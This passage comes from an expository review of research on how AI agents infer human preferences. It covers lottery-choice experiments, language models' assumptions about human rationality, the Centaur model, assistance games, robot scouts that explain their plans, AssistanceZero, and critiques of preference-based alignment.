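| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
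| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, with an economic model in place of the AI agent | 75% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest.

Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better, so nearly everyone chose it and the choice revealed little about them. The preferences of the perfectly rational people in Chan and colleagues' simulations were hard to infer for the same reason.

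### The Allais effects

Six of the 13 pairs in each round tested for a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais, who published on it in 1953. One set used the following probabilities (the prizes here are made up):

| Choice | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: $30 for certain | B: 80% chance of $40 |
| Second | C: 25% chance of $30 | D: 20% chance of $40 |

Someone may well choose A, because it is certain, and then D, because 20% is nearly as good as 25% and the prize is bigger. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, doesn't allow this. On that theory, a person gives each prize a utility, multiplies it by its probability and picks the lottery with the highest total. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, choosing A over B means that:

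u(30) > 0.8 × u(40)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives:

0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40)

So anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D, whatever her utilities. Economists call the switch from A to D the common ratio effect, because the second choice multiplies both chances of winning by the same number.

In a related test, the alternative to A is a lottery with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. Taking a 75% chance of $30 away from both options leaves C and D, so under the theory her preference should again stay the same. A switch here is called the common consequence effect. Ellis and Huang also counted switches in the opposite direction, from riskier to safer. Each participant could show as many as four effects in the first round, and three-quarters showed at least one.

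For each additional effect a person showed, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent using instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent using choices. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed no effects. For people who showed all four, these trends imply an accuracy of about 61% with instructions and 68% with choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more behavioural effects have more to explain when they state their preferences. Someone who follows expected utility theory only needs to convey how much she values different amounts of money, but someone who doesn't may also have to describe how she weighs probabilities. Her choices between lotteries reflect both without her having to separate them.

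Random error could also explain part of the pattern. If someone values A 1 point more than B and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she picks A 73% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in value by four, so she picks C only 56% of the time. She will then choose A and D in 32% of cases, and B and C in 15%, even though her preferences fit the theory. A person who chose entirely at random would show two of the four effects on average.

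The count of effects therefore partly measures carelessness, and careless people are hard to predict from any kind of evidence. But carelessness is a weaker explanation for why accuracy fell more with the instructions than with the record of choices, since it should have made that record less reliable too.

### How well people describe their own preferences

Claude wrote a description for each person, using their 13 choices and the same directions the person had been given. An agent that saw only this description got 73% right, which was significantly better than with the person's own text and not significantly different from the result with the choices themselves. So words can convey nearly everything useful in the 13 choices. On average, the participants' own descriptions conveyed less, although they had the same choices in front of them when writing.

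Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. They used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. An instruction to take the highest chance of winning doesn't specify how much money the person would give up for a better chance.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, reached 74% with Claude's descriptions and 71% with its own, which counts against the explanation that Claude's prose is simply easier for Claude to follow. The quality of the description seems to matter, and a description by an AI isn't always better than one by a person.

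It is less clear that people *can't* describe their preferences. The two or three sentences people wrote may reflect limited effort, and Ellis and Huang found a smaller gap between the agents for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI. The agent also couldn't ask questions. It might have learned a lot from asking just one, such as how much of the average payment the person would give up for a safer lottery.

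The experiment's measure of success also favours showing preferences through choices over stating them. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payment" but picks a safer lottery with a lower average when she chooses for herself. An agent that follows her instruction is marked wrong. The new lotteries were also very similar to the old ones, and two of the new pairs were old pairs with prizes ten times as large. An agent that books flights may have no earlier choice that resembles the next one, but a written instruction can still cover it.

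People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% had picked the better one, which is not distinguishable from chance. Most people (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who chose the agent based on their instructions thought it did better than the other, when on average it did worse. Like the user with the two switches, they were wrong about what the machine would do, and explanations from it might have helped.

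An agent could use both sources, but somebody has to decide what happens when they conflict. The two agents disagreed about roughly a quarter of the new choices. When Claude had both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own such cases. Ellis and Huang attribute this to differences in how the two companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation. A user who switches from one model to the other therefore changes how much weight her instructions get relative to her past choices, probably without knowing it.

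### Is a realistic model necessary?

The economic model in the last row of the table is an expected-utility model with random error. It describes a person by her aversion to risk, ρ, and the reliability of her choices, β. Economists usually make the utility of x dollars proportional to x^(1−ρ) for values of ρ below 1, and the Boltzmann formula then turns the difference in expected utility into the probability of choosing each lottery. At ρ = 0 she cares only about the average payment, and as ρ rises she becomes more cautious. In the example above, she prefers A and C if ρ is above about 0.22, and B and D if it is below, so the model can explain choosing A and D only as a mistake.

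It still predicted 75% of the new choices, statistically the same as Claude's 74%. Ellis and Huang found similar results for a version of prospect theory, which does allow for Allais effects. In this experiment, neither the more realistic theory nor Claude predicted people's choices measurably better than a simple formula that leaves out these well-known effects.

This is good evidence that a simple model can be enough to forecast choices like these, but weaker evidence that realism doesn't matter. Thirteen choices are very few for estimating a more complicated theory, so estimation error may have cancelled out any advantage it had. Counting correct predictions also ignores confidence, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% scores as well as one that gives it 99%. And because the screen displayed all the probabilities, the lotteries involved none of the temptation or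 false beliefs that make simple models fail in other settings.

A model that is accurate on average can also be consistently wrong about a particular person. If someone values certainty for its own sake, the model treats her choice of D after A as a mistake, and an agent using the model to choose for her would "correct" it each time.

### Language models that expect rational people

An agent given short instructions has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions about people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, examined these assumptions in language models from 2024. They asked the models to predict what a person would pick in 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had answered.

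When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest expected value. For people's real choices, that correlation was 0.48. Without the reasoning, the predictions were erratic, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do than when they asked it about people.

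Liu and his colleagues also tested inference in the other direction, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that somebody liked a particular sweet. For example, taking it instead of two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. However, people's ranking matched a model in which the chooser is almost perfectly rational, so people seem to expect others to be more rational than people actually are.

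Liu and colleagues' results show that a machine can agree with people about what a choice means while both make the same wrong assumption about how people choose. This is a problem for any method that uses human judges as its standard, such as the one Evans and colleagues used for the walker's route.

Later models may have different faults. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models experiments that psychologists and economists designed for people. As the models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like. On questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often answered rationally. But the experiments tested how the models themselves answer, and a model that answers like a person may still predict people badly.

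Not all the errors are in the direction of perfect rationality. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two OpenAI models the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict each person's lottery choices. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people made. The models' predictions were worse in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

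### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

A more direct approach is to train a language model on what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur this way in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

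Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the actual responses of people not in its training data, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models (figures converted from the paper's error scores). It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in an experiment with a new cover story, one with an extra option and one on logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data.

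The comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to a person by reading her earlier choices. According to *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of those choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the critics removed the task description, but did worse than them in other tests without the earlier choices.

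*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a shortcut can mislead. Suppose a player chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice is right most of the time, but it misses the moment when she notices the change and switches. A simulated player that follows this rule tends to stay with the same machine whatever happens.

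Namazova and her colleagues therefore let Centaur play using its own earlier choices. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama behaved more like the learner they used as a standard, but was worse at predicting that learner. This part of the evidence is limited because the learner was a simple program, not a person.

Namazova and colleagues also used a game in which people explore more when they have more turns left, and Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game. These findings can both be true because the two groups tested different things. Binz and colleagues looked at Centaur's total score and a statistical measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better option as the turns ran out.

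Simulated choices can still be useful for research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on Centaur. The researchers checked these theories against ten experiments with human participants and report that such theories can hold for real people too.

But for an assistant, the rule that people repeat themselves has the same weakness as the claim that the tea drinker acts from habit. Binz and his colleagues acknowledge that their data contain little about how individuals differ and come mostly from Western, educated and rich populations.

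### Predicting a choice and knowing a preference

Even a perfect forecast of behaviour can leave out what an assistant needs to know. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. She can't resist crisps, so she has always bought a few small bags. The pantry detects that she eats whatever crisps are there and gradually replaces the small bags with large ones. It predicts her eating correctly, but she ends up eating far more crisps than she wants to.

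More records of her eating won't solve this. Kleinberg and his colleagues compare the problem to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return. A submarine's crew can turn that time into a distance only if they know how fast sound travels through the water. Similarly, a machine needs a human model to infer preferences from behaviour.

The same difficulty arises when a machine learns from experts. Developers who want to automate X-ray reading usually train a program to predict radiologists' diagnoses. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts the diagnoses perfectly will reproduce those errors, and the training data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working.

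An audit of real Facebook use found that the main feed ranked posts from friends of a different race lower in the United States, and posts from friends of a different religion lower in India, even after accounting for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from friends inside and outside their own group about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure made people's choices more biased.

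On this evidence, people's statements were a better guide to their considered wishes than their clicks. The lottery result was the reverse, partly because the researchers used a different standard of correctness. Ellis and Huang scored both agents against people's later choices, so they could not have found that a statement was right and the choice wrong. If the auditors had used later clicks as their standard, earlier clicks might well have been the better guide there too. The survey answers also have a weakness, since people may say what sounds fair.

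Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using several kinds of behaviour together. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading to the end or writing a comment, so a large difference between clicks and these other behaviours is a sign that clicks are misleading. A company could also survey a few users carefully, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. Even a partial correction can help. Search engines improved when their developers allowed for people's habit of clicking on the first few results even when better ones were further down.

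These methods still depend on a decision about which behaviour to trust. Kleinberg and his colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It seems right for the pantry's owner, who bought small bags because she knew what she would do with a large one. It is harder to apply to the person who chose A and then D. She may change her mind when somebody shows her the multiplication by 0.25, or she may reply that she values certainty, and the agent cannot determine from her past choices which answer she would give.

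## Robot scouts that explain their plans and learn from the answers

When an agent can't work out a person's wants from her past choices, it can propose something and see how she responds. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game built around this exchange. Three robot scouts look for a safe path across an unknown map, and a human commander accepts or rejects the routes they suggest. The scouts infer from her answers how much each goal of the mission matters to her. In two of the game's three versions, they also explain their suggestions so she can see what they have understood so far.

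### One round of the game

The map has 400 squares, and a scout sees only what is close to it. Besides reaching the far corner, the scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting resources. These goals compete, since a scout that stops to inspect a device arrives later. The commander sees how much each goal matters, as four percentages that add up to 100. She can't give the scouts these numbers or steer them herself. The scouts begin by assuming 25% for each goal.

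A round has four steps:

1. Each scout proposes a route. Together, the three routes form the plan that would be best if the scouts' current estimate of her percentages were right.
2. The commander accepts or rejects each route.
3. The scouts update their estimate.
4. The scouts move. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the map allows. After a rejection, it makes a new plan from the updated estimate and doesn't ask again, because repeated asking would turn the commander into a remote control.

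The scouts could instead propose the routes on which the commander's answers would teach them the most. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because those tend to be the routes the scouts are least sure about. A commander who kept seeing such proposals might think the scouts unreliable.

### Learning from a rejection

The scouts score a plan by a weighted sum of what it achieves for each goal, and they assume that the commander follows the Boltzmann model:

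P(she accepts a route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(score with the route − score without it)))

Suppose her mission puts 70% of the weight on time and 10% on each of the other goals (these numbers are made up). A scout proposes a detour that gains 4 points for bombs and loses 2 for time. If the scouts weight every goal at 25%, the detour is worth 0.5 points, and at β = 1 they predict a 62% chance that she will accept it. With her real weights, the detour is worth −1 point and the chance is only 27%.

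She rejects it, and the scouts move their weights in the direction that makes her answer more likely. With a step size of 0.05, the weight on time rises from 25% to 33%, and the weight on bombs falls to 14%.

The scouts also take into account that she knows they are learning. They assume she tends to pick the answer that will bring their estimate closest to her real weights. Accepting the detour would have moved their estimate towards bombs, and she rejected it, so they move the estimate further towards time. They can't measure the distance to her real weights, so they measure the distance to their newly updated estimate instead.

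### What the explanations changed

Yuan and colleagues recruited psychology students from two Californian universities and randomly assigned each to one version of the game. The version without explanations showed only the proposed routes. Brief explanations added the main benefit of each route, such as being among the best 1% for saving time. Full explanations also gave the drawbacks and showed how the scouts' weights had changed. The scouts used the same learning method in every version.

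The main measure was Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the scouts' ranking of the four goals matches the mission's, −1 if it is the reverse, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs are in the right order, and 0.5 means that 75% are.

| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 45 | 45 | 45 |
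| Match between the scouts' estimate and the mission (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The explanations improved the scouts' inference. The gap between the groups appeared in the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end, though the effects of brief and full explanations did not differ significantly.

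The students also guessed the scouts' current weights at regular intervals. Those who saw no explanations did not get better at guessing as the game went on, while those who saw full explanations were more accurate than both other groups in the second half. But trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the scouts always reached their destination, regardless of any misunderstandings along the way.

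Full explanations gave students a better picture of the scouts' beliefs, but the students' answers didn't become measurably more useful. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the students may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that the eight possible combinations of answers may have been too few to express what they had learned. A simpler possibility is that a commander mainly needs to understand the proposal. Once she knows that a route saves time, she can check it against her mission without knowing what the scouts believe. If so, full explanations took ten minutes of the students' time and helped the scouts little. But they could still help someone like the user with the two switches, who doesn't know what her machine will do.

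The differences between the groups may be somewhat overstated. Yuan and colleagues removed 13 students whose results were unusually high or low, seven of them from the group with full explanations. Removing people based on the result being measured can make groups look more distinct than they are. They also left the question of whether better estimates lead to better missions for later work. Like the flight-booking game, this one assigned people their values, so it didn't capture any doubt people might have about their own values.

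### Assistance games

The scouts and their commander are playing an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled in 2016. Both players receive a reward that only the person knows, so she gains by teaching the robot, and the robot gains by learning what she wants.

This creates a circle. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on what it thinks she is trying to do. The 2016 solution assumed that both players were rational and had agreed on their strategies beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the rational person with one who follows a version of the Boltzmann model:

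P(action | her goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the team, given the robot's current belief)

An action that corrects the robot's belief now has a higher value, so she is more likely to choose it. Fisac and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which her actions and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent with each other.

#### Soup or salad

In their example, a person is cooking with a robot that doesn't know the recipe. She wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, and salad needs chopped spinach. She and the robot can both chop, but only the robot can purée or toast. On her second turn, she waits.

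A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, she might wait even if she wanted salad, leaving the spinach to the robot. Her waiting is then only weak evidence against salad, so the robot keeps believing she wants salad and they fail to make the soup.

The robot designed by Fisac and colleagues interprets the same behaviour differently because it assumes she knows it is unsure. If she wanted salad, she would probably have added the spinach to make this clear. Suppose the robot initially gives soup a probability of 20%, and expects her to wait 90% of the time if she wants soup and 10% of the time if she wants salad. When she waits, the probability of soup rises to 69%.

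Fisac and colleagues also simulated a version with four recipes. The table shows how often the team cooked the right one:

| The simulated person | She acts as if the robot knew, and it reads her literally | She teaches, and it expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps a lot here unless the person makes many mistakes. But the simulated teacher behaved exactly as the robot expected, and real people may not.

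Even two perfect reasoners can misunderstand each other. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. If she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue whenever she wants red. This convention and the one where the colours match are both equilibria, so the robot has to guess which one she is using. Fisac and colleagues note that people usually settle on the more obvious convention, and they think robots will have to learn to do this too.

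### People who don't teach

The main objection, which Milli and Dragan (2019) raised in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, is that people may simply act without trying to teach anything. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to her destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who simply acts takes each route half the time, while a person who is teaching always crosses the grass to show that it's allowed.

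The robot sees her take the pavement. A literal robot that started at 50% now gives a 67% probability that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain of it, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she just happened to take the pavement, that certainty has no basis. The literal robot can also be wrong about her, but then it learns less than it could have.

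Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff. The proof compares the pairings one change at a time:

- With a person who teaches, the robot that expects teaching does at least as well as the literal robot, because its designer chose the best response to a teacher.
- With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who simply acts, because the proof assumes that teaching never makes things worse.
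- With a person who simply acts, the literal robot does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching, because it is the best response to her.

A robot that takes a teacher's behaviour literally therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is safer.

This is true of the worst case, but a designer chooses only the robot, not the person. Suppose the robot that expects teaching earns 100 points with someone who teaches and 55 with someone who simply acts, while the literal robot earns 70 and 60. These numbers fit the theorem. Yet if half of all people teach, the robot that expects teaching averages 77.5 points and the literal one 65. The theorem doesn't settle which robot to build, so the evidence about real people matters more.

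#### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan took this evidence from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and they received the learner's points as a bonus. The instructions described the learner as another person, not a robot.

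Milli and Dragan then had simulated robots infer the reward function from the recorded moves. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who simply acted than the literal robot did with people who taught. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that people told to teach don't always do it. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who had no learner to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The first robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so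 real people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

They also gave the robot a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. It predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. Milli and Dragan show with a small example how this can happen, retold here with cooks. Three people want soup, and two of them fetch the blender while one waits. Six people want salad, and two of them wait while four wash spinach. Both of the robot's candidate models are right about the people who want soup:

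| Model | Chance that someone who wants salad waits | How well it predicts the nine actions | Probability it gives to all nine correct recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 (correct) | Four times as well as B | 12.5% |
| B | 2/3 (too high) | | 14.8% |

The robot starts by giving each recipe a probability of 50%. When somebody waits, model A leaves the probability of salad at 50%, while model B raises it to 67%, and salad is right for two of the three people who waited. Model B's error helps only because it offsets a starting probability that was too low for salad. (The paper misprints the last figure for model B, but its conclusion holds.) More generally, a model can predict better by learning how common each action is, without getting better at telling apart people who want different things.

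Milli and Dragan recommend reading people literally and making robots easier to teach. The explanations given by Yuan and colleagues' scouts are one way to make teaching easier. The scouts also assume that the commander is teaching, but because every group played with the same scouts, the experiment doesn't show whether this assumption helped.

### Reasons in a person's own words

The commander could reject a detour but couldn't say that it would take too long. The scouts would have learned from one such remark which of the four weights to change. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), by Sumers and colleagues, distinguishes instructions to a machine, such as "take the left path", from descriptions of the reward function, such as "time matters more to me than resources". A description often serves as the reason for an instruction.

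Whether an instruction or a description is more useful depends on how much the machine will have to decide alone. Suppose a scout has three routes to choose from on every map, and only one is right. An instruction ensures it takes the right route on today's map, but on any other map it still has to guess and is right a third of the time. Suppose a description gives it an 80% chance of picking the right route on any map, including today's. On a single map the instruction is better, with 1 right choice against an average of 0.8. Over ten maps, the description leads to 8 right choices on average and the instruction to 4.

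*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) also found in simulations that instructions worked best when the speaker knew which situation the machine would face, while descriptions worked best across many possible situations. The listener could simultaneously infer the speaker's reward function and how far ahead she was thinking. This matters because a speaker may say "take the left path" because of a lasting preference or only because there is a puddle on the right.

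Sumers and colleagues tested the idea with people. They report that their model predicted how people chose what to say, and that a machine that reasoned about those choices could recover the reward functions people were trying to convey. A person's stated reasons are therefore evidence of her preferences, just as her actions are, and the machine needs a model of how she comes to give them. Stated reasons can also be poor evidence. In the lottery experiment, people described their own preferences less fully than an AI did.

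### Learning from people who build houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only on small grids with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the building game Minecraft. A player sees the blueprint of a house, and an AI assistant has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. The player and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

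A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from action. Their program predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves.

To train the assistant, they needed a simulated player, and they compared eight. Two pursued the reward directly, one of them with roughly Boltzmann errors. Three imitated recordings of five real people, who had played 18 games between them. The last three combined imitation with planning. These are the results for four of them, with the probabilities converted from the paper's error scores:

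| Simulated player | Typical probability it gave to a real person's next action | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann | 0.0005% | 99% |
| Strong planner | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each simulated player and tested each assistant with all eight players. The assistants trained with the two reward-seeking players did worst. This is some of the most direct evidence that assuming people are more rational than they are makes a machine less helpful. However, six of the eight test partners were based on the recordings, which may have favoured assistants trained with similar players.

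Players that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants, even though pure imitation predicted people's actions slightly better. Milli and Dragan's warning about prediction applies here too, though for a different reason. The pure imitators' small errors built up over a game, making them much slower than people.

Sixteen people then tried the assistant trained with one of the combined models. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone.

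The participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them. The player didn't have to explain, because the assistant had learned from examples what people's actions reveal about their plans. Designers also didn't have to decide whether people teach, since the recordings included whatever teaching the five players did. But the test with people included only one human model, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing that model. The blueprint also gave every player a definite goal, which people asking for help often lack.

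### Proposals that are hard to judge

The scouts treat a rejection as evidence that the commander doesn't want what a route offers. She may also reject a proposal because working out whether it's any good would take too much effort. A programmer might turn down an AI system's rewrite of a whole program for this reason, even if it would be an improvement, and accept a small fix that she can check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this effort to the Boltzmann model:

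P(she accepts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(gain − ρ × effort)))

The gain is how much better the proposed result is for her than what she has now. The effort grows with the size of the change, ρ sets how much effort puts her off, and κ plays the role of β. In one illustration, Zhu and colleagues let the gain equal the size of the change and the effort equal its square, with κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The last column below uses a standard measure of how much her answer reveals about ρ:

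| Size of change | Gain | ρ × effort | Chance that she accepts | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The assistant learns most about her limits from a change of size 3, which she will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is always one she is more likely to reject than accept. An assistant that tries only to get its proposals accepted will therefore miss the best chances to learn.

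Ignoring effort can also mislead the assistant about her wishes. Suppose it thinks that a change of size 3 is equally likely to be worth 3 points or −3 points to her, and she rejects the change. Without the effort term, the assistant becomes 95% sure that she dislikes the change, but with the term it is only 55% sure, because she would probably have rejected such a large change even if she liked it.

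Zhu and colleagues tested an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each answer. In one task, the simulated users' preferred goal was hard to reach through small changes, and large changes made it hard to judge. The assistant reached the goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for one that used the same model of the user but considered only the next proposal. Planning ahead did not help when proposals were easy to judge.

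In a second task, the assistant could make only two proposals. It could go straight for one of two goals, or first propose a small step towards one of them to see how the user reacted. The planner always proposed the small step first and reached the right goal in 81.5% of runs. Assistants that didn't consider what they would learn went straight for a goal and chose the right one about 55% of the time.

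All the users were simulated, and they followed the same formula that the assistant used to interpret them. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the right measure of effort will differ from task to task. In their model, effort depends only on the size of the change, but a good explanation could reduce that effort. The scouts' brief explanations may have done so, since they spared the commander the work of finding out what each route was for. A rejection would then more often mean that she didn't want the route, and less often that she couldn't judge it.

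## A proposal to stop treating preferences as basic

The commander in the scouting game saw her four percentages on the screen, so the scouts had something definite to find. Most alignment methods assume that people outside the laboratory have something similar in their heads, and that a machine should infer it and then satisfy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the preferentist approach and argue against it. They break it into four claims, two about rationality and two about what a machine should do for people:

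| Claim | Main objections | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a reward function can represent | People make systematic errors, and some of their values have no common scale | Models of people who have limited time and thought and weigh several separate values |
| A rational agent maximises expected utility, so advanced AI systems should too | A rational agent needn't rank every pair of options, and the theory doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable | AI systems that rank options only within a task and can reason about norms |
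| A machine serves one person by satisfying her preferences | Her preferences change, depend on context and may reflect social pressure | The standards of a good assistant |
| A machine serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences | The combined answers may not match what is good for people or fair to them | Norms for each kind of system, which the people it affects negotiate |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target of alignment. They still think preferences are useful evidence of people's values and reasons, because that is where preferences come from.

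These claims are common among alignment researchers, who seldom defend them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, published by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues in August 2026, reviews 94 papers about value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% didn't define values. The sample came from papers that cite four influential works, most of them on RLHF, so the high share of preference-based methods is unsurprising. The review also classes 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but the people classifying them agreed with each other on that question only 51% of the time. The most useful finding is how few papers define values. Preferences may still be a good stand-in for values, but researchers can't explain why without saying what values are.

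### Bad choices and missing preferences

People may have preferences but act on them badly. The walker wanted the café meal but bought a doughnut, and most raters who get the Linda question wrong would probably rather get it right. In these cases people have preferences for the machine to recover, and a more accurate human model helps it do so.

But there may also be no preference to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may understand both options, reason without mistakes and still be unable to rank them, because they are good and bad in such different ways.

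It is tempting to call this a tie. Suppose the move would bring her $50,000 a year (the figures here are made up). If the two options were exactly tied, a raise to $52,000 would settle the matter. More likely she would still be torn, although she certainly prefers $52,000 to $50,000 in the same country. If we treat "can't rank" as "equal", her reward function r has to satisfy three conditions:

- r(stay) = r(move for $50,000)
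- r(stay) = r(move for $52,000)
- r(move for $52,000) > r(move for $50,000)

No reward function can do this, because the first two lines make the two moves equal. A machine that uses the Boltzmann model will fit one anyway. If she picks each option about half the time when pressed to choose, the machine infers that she values them equally. It then treats her political freedom as worth a fixed amount, and will advise her to emigrate for anything more.

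A defender of complete preferences could reply that she has an exact price but can't see it clearly, so the noise in her estimate outweighs the extra $2,000. Her choices would look much the same either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which some people's preferences were incomplete, but few people make a decision like this one often enough for a machine to tell whether their preferences are complete.

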